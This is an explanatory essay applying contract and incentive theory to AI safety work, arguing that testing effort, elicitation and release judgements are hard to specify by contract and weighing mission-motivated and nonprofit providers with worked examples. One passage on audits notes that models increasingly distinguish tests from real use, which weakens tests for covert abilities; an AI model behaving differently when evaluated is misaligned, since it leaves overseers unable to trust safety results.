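# Trusting mission-motivated organisations with safety work that contracts cannot fully specify

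## What safety work is hard to write into a contract?

AI safety work is the testing, research and decision-making meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and decide whether to release it. Outside evaluators test some of the same models, and universities and nonprofit groups do research funded by governments and philanthropists.

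Everyone who depends on safety work takes part of it on trust. A builder can count the bricks he ordered, but a government that wants a model thoroughly tested has no comparable check, because thoroughness depends largely on how hard the testers looked for results their employer did not want. One response is to give such work to organisations and people who care about the result for its own sake and would do it properly even if nobody checked. Whether that is wise depends first on which parts of the work an ordinary contract can secure.

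### Why not leave safety to the market?

Companies have commercial reasons to make AI safe, since a model that leaks its customers' data will lose customers. But many of the potential harms fall on third parties, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm falls on that person rather than the developer. Companies also have less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Lawsuits could make developers pay for some of the harm, but Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing liability law can achieve this,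 because a harm can be hard to trace to any one design choice, and developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It models a developer that sells access to its AI model to other firms, which bear costs of their own when the model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the developer gains from safety, and competition among its customers generally raises its investment. This seems right but limited. Because the mechanism depends on customers' own costs, it gives the developer no incentive to prevent harms that never reach a customer. Customers can also pay extra for safety only if they can tell a safer model from a less safe one.

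### Contracts with gaps in them

If the market falls short, the obvious remedy is to write down the safety work one wants and to pay or punish accordingly. Economists analyse such arrangements in terms of a principal, the party that wants work done, and an agent, the party that does it. (AI researchers also call a system that acts on its own an agent. In economics the word means a person or an organisation.)

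*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the ideal arrangement as a "complete contingent contract", an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are far from complete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and no enforcer could establish some facts at a reasonable cost. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is an incomplete contract because the parties probably did not mean the seller to deliver after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

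The power to decide whatever a contract leaves open is called the residual control right. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture in economics, identifies it with ownership. His example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Since the mine's owner decides what kind of coal to dig, the plant must pay a high price for better coal or put up with the ash. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, he could have ordered its manager to dig a different kind of coal.

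A contract can also leave a gap when both sides can see what is happening. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, but verifiable only if they can prove it to an outsider such as a court or regulator. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) apply this distinction to private prisons in *The Proper Scope of Government*. Suppose a contractor saves money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards. The government and the contractor both know that the prison has got worse, but the contract is too vague for the change to breach it, and the loss appears in no accounts that a court could examine. The part of a service's quality that a contract cannot enforce for this reason is its non-contractible quality.

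Theorists have disputed how much this distinction matters. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued, roughly, that two parties who both observe a fact can often design a procedure to reveal it, in which each reports what happened and lying costs money. According to an article on VoxEU, an economics site, this argument led Hart away from residual control rights in nearly all his recent work. The objection is weaker for AI safety because it requires a buyer who can see the quality of the work.

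Often the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether a service was the one they needed. Economists call such a service a credence good. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a broken cooler. The mechanic may replace the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, or fit only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler. The paper also describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

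The dentists offered too much treatment, but the worry with safety testing is that the provider does too little. A badly repaired cooler starts to leak again, whereas a thinly tested model may do no harm for years because nobody happens to misuse it. Even a carefully tested model may cause a disaster, so the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the testing. In the standard economic model that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, the market can stop the cheating if either the seller is liable for an inadequate service or the customer can verify which service she got, provided other conditions also hold. At present, safety testers face little liability for inadequate work, and their customers have little ability to verify what was done.

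### Sorting safety work by what an outsider can prove

Some safety work is easy to write into a contract, and publishing a report is the clearest example. In spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a report on a new model (o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) that covered its performance on chemical and biological tests, and anyone could check that the reports existed. A company can prove almost as easily that it ran a named test, provided it keeps records of the run.

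The quality of the report or the test is harder to establish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares those three reports with a common reporting standard and finds that none gives a well-developed account of elicitation conditions. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the task, supplying tools or allowing more attempts. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored low because it is harmless or because the testers made too little effort.

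Four parts of the work resist proof more stubbornly:

- The effort spent looking for unwelcome results. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen can stop after a handful of prompts fail, or they can spend weeks on other prompts, better tools and extra training. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies do too little of this, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell how much it matters.
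- The care taken in isolating a test. To measure hacking skill, testers may put a model in a closed network with practice targets. A contract can require isolation. The hours that somebody spends hunting for an overlooked route to the internet leave little to show for themselves unless the model finds the route first.
- The choice of research question. A group with a grant to study deception by AI models can pick a question sure to produce a publishable paper, or one whose likely answer is that a popular detection method does not work. Both fit the grant.
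- The judgement that a model is not ready. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Were the safeguards enough, or should the companies have waited? The evidence was incomplete, and a court would struggle to establish what a conscientious company would have decided.

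A provider can run the test named in a contract, meet every written term and still do poor work, because the score can depend on how the test is set up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on which the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly. Its scores tripled when OpenAI reran the test with a different harness, the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its moves. One setting let the model retain its earlier reasoning from step to step, and the other condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning.

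ARC-AGI-3 does not test for anything dangerous, but if it did, a developer that had promised to run it and publish the score could satisfy the wording of that promise with the lower figure. OpenAI had a reason to look for the missing settings because a high score on a puzzle test makes a model look good. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge can mean delay and expense, so a developer has much less reason to look for settings that raise it. A contract could now require both settings, just as the power plant could now add a limit on ash, but it could not have required a setting that nobody had yet thought of.

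Simply paying more for the parts of the work that a principal can measure does not help either. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991, and UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives the example of a teacher whose pay depends heavily on pupils' test scores, and who therefore has reason to neglect their creativity, which is harder to measure. Economists call pay a high-powered incentive when it varies strongly with measured results and a low-powered one when it varies little. An evaluator who received a bonus for each completed test would probably complete more tests and examine each one less carefully.

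The line between what an outsider can and cannot prove moves with access. Public information, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe, rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose that auditors examine internal records and interview staff, and they set out four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, and so have a stake in the demand for audits.)

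Even full access would leave some doubt, because a well-meaning provider may still not know how good its own test was. Bengio and colleagues say that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that current tests for covert abilities are weak partly for this reason.

### Four relationships

These gaps open up between different parties, and the same company can be the agent in one relationship and the principal in another.

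| Principal | Agent | What the terms can fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, usually through a government | A developer | Publishing a safety policy, reporting incidents, running certain tests | How hard to search for danger, when to hold back a release |
| A developer | Its safety staff | Duties, salary, deadlines | How far to pursue a worrying result, whether to object to a release |
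| A developer | An outside evaluator | The fee, the dates, the models to test | How inventive the testing is, how bluntly to state bad news |
| A funder | A grantee | The budget, the topic, a final report | Which question to ask, when to abandon a line of work |

The same reasoning applies to the public and a developer, even though they sign no contract. Hart and colleagues note that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract. The developer decides whatever the rules do not settle.

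The government in the prison example at least wanted a good prison, whereas a developer may not want all the thoroughness it is paying for. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. The public also relies on the findings of outside evaluators, but an evaluator that needs non-public information usually works under a bespoke contract with the developer. Outsiders seldom see the terms, and the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the access they had, so readers cannot tell how much the developer's influence mattered.

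A funder normally does want good research. Its problem is that the grantee knows the subject better and chooses the next experiment.

### What "mission-motivated" means

The principal in all four relationships would worry less if the agent cared about safety for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, define a mission as the features of a project that make some people value its success beyond the money they receive. A motivated agent values success in that way, such as a doctor committed to saving lives or a researcher committed to advancing knowledge. An organisation is mission-motivated when the people who control it value the mission beyond profit and use their residual control rights accordingly. The mission can be something other than safety, as when founders sincerely want AI to cure diseases quickly.

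Besley and Ghatak describe the principal's type and the agent's type separately, and the two may not match. An organisation with a sincere mission can employ people who came for the salary, and a devoted researcher can work for a company that seeks only profit. Two sincere parties may also disagree, as doctors do about the right way to treat a patient. A researcher who took a job to prevent misuse of AI and a founder who wants cures soon could both be sincere and still disagree about a release date.

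The convictions of staff do not bind their employer either, so a company can release a model that most of its researchers would have held back. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) points out that private companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and that an employee who puts the public first often suffers serious personal consequences. He calls it unacceptable for people affected by AI to have to rely on developers' personal convictions. Some AI developers have since become public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. This changes the directors' duty but still leaves the decision with them.

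## Why might a provider that cares about the mission outperform one that seeks profit?

If a contract cannot specify how hard a tester should look for problems, the tester's effort depends on what the tester wants. Economists have modelled the case for providers that care about the mission, and some of the results are surprising. In one model, a public employee who doesn't care about the public still serves it better than a private contractor does. In another, a bonus for good results can make a devoted worker's output worse.

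### Cutting corners that the contract allows

The prison paper by Hart and colleagues contains the simplest version of the problem. A manager runs a facility for a government and can put effort into finding ways to cut its costs. Each cut also lowers quality a little, in ways the contract does not forbid.

Their example of a bad outcome is a detention centre in New Jersey that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the work by underbidding a rival, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified what types of workers it should hire, but ESMOR found it could meet those terms with guards who had previously watched over goods in warehouses. (It also broke the contract's terms on training, which is an enforcement problem.) Similarly, a safety tester whose contract asks only for an evaluation of hacking ability might replace three weeks of expert probing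 with an automated script.

Some numbers show how far a selfish manager will go. They are illustrative and do not come from Hart and colleagues. Suppose that effort e costs the manager e, saves 4√e in running costs and does damage worth e to quality. The square root means that the first economies save a lot and later ones save less. Society's net gain is the saving, minus the damage, minus the manager's effort:

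4√e − e − e

This is largest at e = 1, where the saving is 4 and the net gain is 2.

A private contractor has the right to run the facility as he likes, so he needs nobody's permission to cut costs. He keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, so he maximises 4√e − e by cutting costs until e = 4. This leaves him 4 better off and the public 4 worse off. The net gain is zero because the later cuts do enough harm to cancel the benefit of the early ones.

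A public employee in the same job needs the government's approval before he changes anything. The government weighs the saving against the damage, and Hart and colleagues assume that it and the employee share the difference equally. If the employee is irreplaceable, he gets half of (4√e − e) and pays for his own effort, so he chooses e = 4/9 and the net gain is 1.78. He cuts costs too little, but here that is a much smaller mistake than cutting them too much. His incentive is weaker if the government can dismiss him and keep some of his ideas. If it could carry out half of them without him, his share would fall to a quarter, he would choose e = 0.16, and the net gain would be 1.28.

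The employee in this story is as selfish as the contractor, but he behaves better because someone who cares about the damage can see it and refuse to allow it.

Hart and colleagues favour private contractors for some services. A manager can also put effort into improving quality, and a contractor has at least as strong an incentive to do so as a government employee. The contractor must bargain with the government for a higher price and gets half the value of the improvement, while the employee gets at most half. They favour private garbage collection, where cheap labour does little damage, and private weapons manufacture, where invention matters and the buyer can specify how the weapon must perform. They oppose private maximum-security prisons, at least while limiting the use of force against prisoners matters to the public. On the same reasoning, a profit-seeking company could safely run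 a fixed list of test questions on an AI model. It might also be the better choice for inventing new tests, provided the buyer could recognise a good one. The open-ended search for dangerous behaviour looks more like running a prison, so the same reasoning counts against giving that work to a profit-seeking company.

### Letting the contractor care

Now suppose the contractor cares about the harm to the public and counts each unit of it as a loss of a to himself, where a = 0 means indifference and a = 1 means he feels the harm as if it were his own. This weight is an addition to Hart and colleagues' model, again for illustration. He now maximises 4√e − e − ae, so he chooses e = 4/(1 + a)².

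| Who decides | Effort e | Saving | Damage | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, a = 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Contractor, a = 0.5 | 1.78 | 5.33 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Contractor, a = 1 (the optimum) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Irreplaceable public employee | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The argument holds even if the contractor cares only partly about the public. One who cares half as much as he should delivers 89% of the possible gain and does as well as the irreplaceable employee. Even a quarter of the full concern (a = 0.25) gives 1.28. The first bit of concern does the most good because it stops the worst cost cuts, which save the contractor almost nothing but still harm the public.

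A contractor can also care too much. One with a = 2, who counts the harm at twice its true size, chooses e = 4/9, which brings the gain back down to 1.78. He is like a tester who delays a harmless model for months to rule out one more remote possibility.

The contractor with a = 0.5 and the public employee produce the same gain, but the employee's restraint depends on a government that can see the damage and forbid it. If the buyer cannot see how thorough the work is, bringing it in-house does not help much, because the boss cannot see it either. The contractor's own concern works whether or not anybody is watching, which is much of the case for motivated safety providers.

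Competition can sometimes substitute for a provider's concern for the mission, but only when buyers can judge the work. Hart and colleagues point out that if consumers could judge quality for themselves and choose among competing suppliers, a contractor would lose a dollar of price for every dollar of damage. Competition would in effect set a to 1, so his selfishness would do no harm.

The table may also understate the value of motivation in safety work. Hart and colleagues assume that an additional cost cut never does more damage than it saves, which holds in the example up to e = 4. They acknowledge that real cuts, such as failing to train guards, could break this rule. Skipping two weeks of testing saves two weeks of salaries, but the harm from a dangerous model could be far larger. Suppose the damage were 2e and the buyer could not see it. A contractor with a = 0 would still choose e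 = 4, and society would lose 4. A contractor with a = 0.5 would choose e = 1, and society would gain 1. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 would therefore be worth 5, compared with 1.78 in the original example.

### Hospitals that care about their patients

Health economists met this problem early, because patients often cannot tell how good their treatment was. Chalkley and Malcomson (1998), in *Contracting for Health-Services When Patient Demand Does Not Reflect Quality*, ask how a public insurer should pay hospitals when this is so. A hospital that receives a fixed price per patient keeps whatever it does not spend, and it loses no income over bad care that patients do not notice. A selfish hospital therefore has no reason to provide better care than an inspector can check, and any quality above that level depends on how much the hospital cares about its patients.

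Chalkley and Malcomson find a role here for contracts that depart from a pure fixed price. To see why such contracts can help in the prison example, suppose the buyer reimburses half of the manager's running costs. The manager then keeps only half of each saving, so he maximises 2√e − e and chooses e = 1, which is the optimum, even though he cares about nobody. If he has a = 0.5, reimbursing a quarter is enough, and if he has a = 1, a plain fixed price works best. Reimbursement can therefore substitute for concern, and a provider that cares more needs less of it.

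Hart and colleagues rule out cost-sharing by assuming that no outsider can verify the manager's costs. A hospital's accounts are easier to check than this assumption implies, and an evaluator's probably are too. But cost-sharing works perfectly in the example only because the manager does nothing except cut costs, and the buyer knows exactly how much damage the cuts cause. Reimbursing costs also gives the provider less reason to make harmless savings.

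The trouble gets worse when quality has several dimensions. In a companion paper, *Contracting for Health Services with Unmonitored Quality* (1998), the buyer can vary a hospital's income with the number of patients treated, the total cost of treating them, and the number who ask for treatment. Those three adjustments are too few to get many dimensions of quality right. A safety buyer may be worse off still. High demand for a hospital may be a sign of good care, but many developers could ask for an evaluator because it is lenient.

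### Why a devoted worker needs a smaller bonus

So far the provider has been deciding how much harm to avoid. Besley and Ghatak study how hard a provider works and what a principal should pay for that effort.

In their 2005 model a project either succeeds or fails. The agent's effort e is the probability of success, so an effort of 0.3 means a 30% chance. Effort costs the agent e²/2, which makes each extra bit harder than the last, and the principal cannot see it. The principal can, however, see whether the project succeeded and pay a bonus b if it did. A motivated agent also gets some satisfaction from success, worth θ to her in money. She chooses e to maximise e(b + θ) − e²/2, and the answer is simply

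e = b + θ

Her effort equals the bonus plus her motivation. Both move her equally, but the principal has to pay for only one of them.

How large should the bonus be? If the principal values success at 0.6, his expected gain, leaving aside her fixed wage, is (0.6 − b)(b + θ). A larger bonus makes success more likely and also leaves him less when it comes. The best compromise is half the gap between his valuation and hers, (0.6 − θ)/2, or zero if she values success at least as much as he does. (The 0.6 is illustrative, as are the values of θ that follow.)

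If the agent does not care about the mission (θ = 0), the principal pays a bonus of 0.3 and gets an effort of 0.3. If the agent's motivation is 0.3, the principal pays half the bonus, 0.15, and gets 50% more effort, 0.45, so his expected gain rises from 0.09 to about 0.20. If the agent's motivation reaches 0.6, the principal pays no bonus and still gets an effort of 0.6. These figures assume that no outside offer forces the principal to pay more.

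The principal could get the agent's best effort by offering her the full 0.6 as a bonus, but he would then be giving away everything the project was worth to him. An agent with savings could pay him up front for the right to that bonus, but Besley and Ghatak assume that she has none.

In this model, among organisations with a mission, those that pay the largest bonuses should have the staff who work least hard. Any given agent works harder for a larger bonus, but principals resort to large bonuses when their staff do not share the mission. Besley and Ghatak offer this as an explanation of why for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do.

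### Matching people to missions

In this model, a researcher's motivation depends on who employs them, so the same person may have a motivation of 0.3 with one employer and much less with another. Suppose one funder wants to stop people using AI to build weapons, and a second wants to learn whether AI models deceive their users. One researcher shares the first goal and another shares the second. If each works for the funder with the other goal, their motivation is 0.1, and each funder pays a bonus of 0.25 and gets an effort of 0.35. If they swap, their motivation rises to 0.3, the bonus falls to 0.15 and the effort rises to 0.45.

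Besley and Ghatak prove that any arrangement that pairs principals with agents who have different missions is unstable, because a principal and an agent who share a mission can always make a deal that leaves both better off. Competition between organisations therefore raises productivity by matching people to missions they share, even when no organisation seeks profit. A variety of missions is useful for the same reason. If a government funded safety research through one agency with one idea of safety, it would waste the enthusiasm of everyone who held a different idea.

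When no perfect match is available, the principal can change the mission. Besley and Ghatak consider a case where each side has an ideal mission and loses little from a small departure but a great deal from a large one. If both sides can commit to the mission in a contract, the best choice is halfway between their ideals. The agent then works harder for a smaller bonus. By this reasoning, a company might let its safety researchers choose half of their projects. Full agreement from the start would still be better than compromise.

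Sorting people by mission also makes an organisation rigid, as Besley and Ghatak (2003) describe in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services*. People who joined because of the mission lose motivation when somebody changes it, so these organisations are conservative and slow to change. That rigidity could help a safety group resist commercial pressure towards easier work, but it could be a serious weakness if the main danger turned out to be one that the group was not founded to study.

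Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model explains why a motivated agent works harder for less money, but it does not deal with work whose quality nobody can verify. In the model, the principal pays a bonus on success, and Besley and Ghatak state that the payoffs from success are contractible. To cover safety testing, the model would have to assume that success is hard to observe.

### When the principal can measure only part of the work

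Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, a lecture at the Institutional and Organizational Economics Academy, takes that step. The principal can pay only on a signal, which matches the true outcome with probability q. Effort becomes

e = b(2q − 1) + θ

With q = 0.75, the agent gets her bonus 75% of the time after a success and 25% of the time after a failure. Success therefore raises her chance of the bonus by only 50 percentage points, so the bonus motivates her half as much as it would with a perfectly accurate signal. At q = 0.5, she is equally likely to get the bonus whether she succeeds or fails, so it has no effect on her effort. Her concern for the real outcome motivates her equally at every value of q because it doesn't depend on the signal.

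If the principal still values success at 0.6 and the signal is right 80% of the time, his best bonus for an agent with no motivation is about 0.22, and it buys an effort of about 0.13. An agent with a motivation of 0.3 puts in 0.3 with no bonus at all. So the motivated agent now works more than twice as hard as the other, compared with half as hard again when measurement was perfect. (Ghatak's slides add that the best bonus grows as measurement gets worse. This is not true in general. Here it shrinks from 0.3 to 0.22, because a principal with a poor signal often pays for failure.)

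Safety work usually mixes tasks that a principal can measure with tasks that he cannot. A tester might run standard test questions, which anyone can count, and also spend time on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Call the effort on these m, for measured, and u, for unmeasured. The tester receives a bonus b for each unit of m and has a motivation θ for both. Her cost is

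½(m² + u²) + γmu

where γ says how much the two tasks compete for her attention. If γ = 0 they do not compete, and she chooses u = θ whatever the bonus.

If γ is positive, she raises each effort until its cost at the margin equals its reward. This gives two conditions, b + θ = m + γu and θ = u + γm. Putting the first into the second gives

u = (θ(1 − γ) − γb)/(1 − γ²)

and likewise m = (θ(1 − γ) + b)/(1 − γ²). (The lecture slide has only θ − γb on top of the formula for u, which leaves out a term.) The bonus enters the formula for u with a minus sign, so every increase in pay for the measured task takes something away from the other one. If the formula gives a number below zero, she simply does none of that task.

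Take γ = 0.5, and compare the tester whose motivation is 0.3 with one who does not care.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.3 for measured work |
|---|---|---|
| Tester with no motivation | measured 0, unmeasured 0 | measured 0.3, unmeasured 0 |
| Tester with motivation 0.3 | measured 0.2, unmeasured 0.2 | measured 0.6, unmeasured 0 |

The bonus triples the motivated tester's measured work and wipes out the rest. A principal who looked only at the count of completed tests would be delighted. Her motivation has not changed, since θ is still 0.3 in both columns. She has merely run out of attention for the part of the job that nobody pays for. (Pay may also alter motivation over time. In a paper on how motivation evolves, Besley and Ghatak find that limiting bonuses strengthens people's incentive to become motivated in the first place.)

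Without a bonus (the left-hand column), the motivated tester does some of everything and the other tester does nothing. Weak incentives therefore suit only people who care about the mission.

### When is no bonus really best?

The table is not enough to decide whether the principal should drop the bonus, because the case for flat pay depends on the unmeasured work being hard to replace. The bonus raised the motivated tester's total effort from 0.4 to 0.6. If a unit of one kind of work could replace a unit of the other, she would have produced more with the bonus.

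Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show this with a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finished on time, but no contract can measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder neglects these unmeasured things entirely, and that an hour spent on one part of the job is an hour taken from another. Any reward for speed would then pull all of the builder's attention towards speed, so the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus, even for a builder who does not mind financial risk. They suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and very disruptive.

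Their assumption seems reasonable for a dangerous-capability test, where a thousand standard questions are worth little without serious elicitation, but it remains an assumption. In the table, the two tasks compete only partly, so a small bonus would take some effort from the unmeasured work without eliminating it. *Multitasking, Quality and Pay for Performance* (Kaarbøe and Siciliani, 2008) models a health provider with one verifiable and one unverifiable dimension of quality, and finds that strong incentives can sometimes be best even when the two compete. The safest reading is that bonuses get more dangerous as the unmeasured work becomes more important and the two tasks compete more for the provider's attention.

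Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit, and so needs extra pay only to go beyond it. People who cite their argument often leave this out, but it explains why a builder on a fixed price does any work at all. In a footnote to their example of teachers paid by test scores, they say that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without a financial reason to do so. Flat pay works in these examples because the workers bring some motivation of their own. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that in the extreme case, where principal and agent have exactly the same objective, the principal can get the best possible result with no incentive pay.

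They also suggest that a principal who can divide the work between two people should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. In the two-task example, a motivated tester who did only measured work for a bonus of 0.3 would put in 0.6, and a motivated colleague who did only unmeasured work would put in 0.3 instead of nothing. A company could pay one team to run standard tests quickly and another a flat salary to attack the model however it liked. The second team would still need people who cared. Some of the careful work also can't be assigned to someone else, because the person running a test is often the only one who can notice that something about it looks wrong.

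A principal can also restrict an agent's outside work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the restrictions should be tightest when the principal cannot measure the agent's work for him well, because he then cannot use a bonus to keep the agent's attention on it. By this logic, an evaluator on a flat fee should not be allowed to sell consulting to the developers it evaluates, even if the consulting is harmless in itself.

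Some evidence suggests that firms behave as this theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which choose district by district between employing their own salespeople and using independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. This supports the argument about measurement but provides little evidence about motivation, because the researchers didn't ask whether the salespeople cared about the products.

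### What has to be true of the provider

The motivated provider does better in each of these models because the economist assumes that it is motivated. In practice, a principal has to find a motivated provider and can make several kinds of mistakes in doing so.

A provider may not care about the mission as much as it claims. A buyer who believes that a contractor cares will leave him alone, which gives a contractor who doesn't care a reason to pretend. In the prison example, a government that trusted a contractor with a = 0 would get a net gain of zero, compared with 1.78 from an equally selfish employee. None of these models establishes whether nonprofit status or a good reputation is good evidence of a provider's motivation.

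The principal may also misjudge how motivated an agent is. Besley and Ghatak assume in the 2005 model that everyone can see everyone else's type perfectly. When success is contractible, dropping that assumption makes little difference. A principal who mistakes an indifferent agent for one with a motivation of 0.3, and pays a bonus of 0.15 where he should have paid 0.3, loses about 0.02. He loses the same amount if he makes the opposite mistake. Mistakes do more damage in the two-task example. If he pays an indifferent tester a flat wage, she does nothing, and if he pays a devoted one a bonus of 0.3, he loses all of her unmeasured work. Because safety work is hard to measure, it is also where a principal most needs to know how motivated the agent is. In their review *Prosocial motivation and incentives* (2018), Besley and Ghatak emphasise that differences in motivation make it more important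 to select the right people. Selection is difficult when an indifferent applicant can learn what a devoted one would say.

Finally, the provider may care deeply about something else. Suppose a tester loves designing elegant benchmarks, so her motivation is 0.3 for the measured task and zero for the unmeasured one. She puts 0.3 into the measured task and nothing into the other, just as the indifferent tester did for a bonus of 0.3.

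A sincere provider with the wrong mission can do worse than a selfish one. In the earlier example, a contractor saves 4√e by cutting corners. If the saving is time before a release, a founder who wants AI to cure diseases quickly might value it 50% more than the public does. If he also gives no weight to the damage, he maximises 6√e − e and chooses e = 9. On the public's valuation, the saving is 12, the damage is 9 and the effort is 9, for a net loss of 6, whereas the contractor who cared only about money broke even on the same measure.

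## Does a nonprofit or public-benefit structure make a mission credible?

Any provider can claim to care about safety, so a buyer who cannot judge the work needs evidence that an indifferent provider would find expensive to fake. Giving up the right to profits may provide such evidence. A nonprofit may charge for its work and earn more than it spends, but the non-distribution constraint bars it from paying the surplus to the people who control it.

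Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of nonprofits, the leading one in economics, rests on the rule that they cannot distribute profits to the people who control them. He argued that nonprofits do well where ordinary contracts fail because customers cannot judge what they are buying, as in hospitals, nursing homes and education. The owner of a for-profit nursing home can hire fewer nurses and keep the savings. The manager of a nonprofit home has less to gain from doing so, and families who know this will trust the home more.

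Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that this contract-failure theory explains only part of what nonprofits do. Charitable foundations also control brewers and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the product well, and many colleges are nonprofits even though parents can now look up detailed rankings. The theory still applies to safety testing, because customers there are not well informed.

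### Why a selfish founder might give up the profits

Hansmann's theory explains why a customer would prefer a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, ask why anyone would start one. In their model, a founder sells a service, collects the price, and only then decides how good to make it. Customers foresee what he will do and pay accordingly. In a for-profit firm he keeps the surplus as cash. In a nonprofit he has to take it as perks, such as a better office or longer holidays, which he values less than cash. He also suffers personally when the work is bad, either because he cares about his customers or because it hurts his reputation. The model works even if he is completely selfish, because concern for his reputation is enough.

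An illustrative example shows how a founder might gain by giving up the right to take profits in cash. Suppose that quality q costs q²/2 to provide, customers pay 3 for each unit of quality they expect, and each unit is also worth 1 to the founder in pride or reputation. A nonprofit founder can take profits only as perks, which are worth half as much to him as cash. Once the customer has paid, a for-profit founder maximises q − q²/2, so he chooses q = 1. A nonprofit founder maximises q − q²/4, because spending on quality reduces his perks rather than his cash, so he chooses q = 2.

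| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2 |
| Price | 3 | 6 |
| Surplus after costs | 2.5 | 4 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | 2.5 | 2 |
| Pride or good name | 1 | 2 |
| Founder's total | 3.5 | 4 |

The nonprofit founder loses half the value of his surplus but is still better off, because customers expect better work and pay twice as much for it.

In general, the founder of a nonprofit chooses quality q = b/d, where b is what a unit of quality is worth to him personally and d is the value of perks relative to cash. Nonprofit status therefore multiplies the effect of the founder's existing concern for quality. If b is zero, quality is zero under either legal form.

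The multiplier also shrinks as the surplus becomes easier to take out. If a nonprofit's director can pay himself so well that d rises to 0.9, quality falls from 2 to 1.1, barely better than in the for-profit firm. Ghatak lists high salaries and perks among the main weaknesses of the nonprofit form, and Hwang and Lund observe that the managers of nonprofit businesses are typically well paid. The director of a safety group could also spend the surplus on a research project he enjoys. A buyer should therefore look at how a nonprofit pays its leaders and spends its surplus before relying much on its legal status.

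A founder with a very profitable product also does worse by choosing nonprofit status. Suppose customers would pay 4 for the service even if it had no quality, plus the same 3 for each unit of quality. The for-profit founder's total rises to 7.5, and the nonprofit founder's only to 6. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits. By this reasoning, nonprofit status suits a small evaluator better than an AI developer whose customers would buy its model whether or not anyone had tested it carefully. Similarly, diamond sellers are ordinary businesses, but the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies the stones, is a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that its nonprofit status partly serves to reassure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt the institute.

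The nonprofit form also lets a funder raise quality with an unrestricted donation. A director values a second office improvement less than the first, so the donation makes additional surplus less tempting to him, which lowers d in the formula. A donation to a for-profit firm has no such effect, because another dollar of cash is still worth a dollar to the owner.

Nonprofit status does not make a mission credible if the founder can charge high prices as a nonprofit, convert to a for-profit company and keep the money. Glaeser and Shleifer think American law restricts this well enough to make nonprofit status fairly credible, though they acknowledge some abuses.

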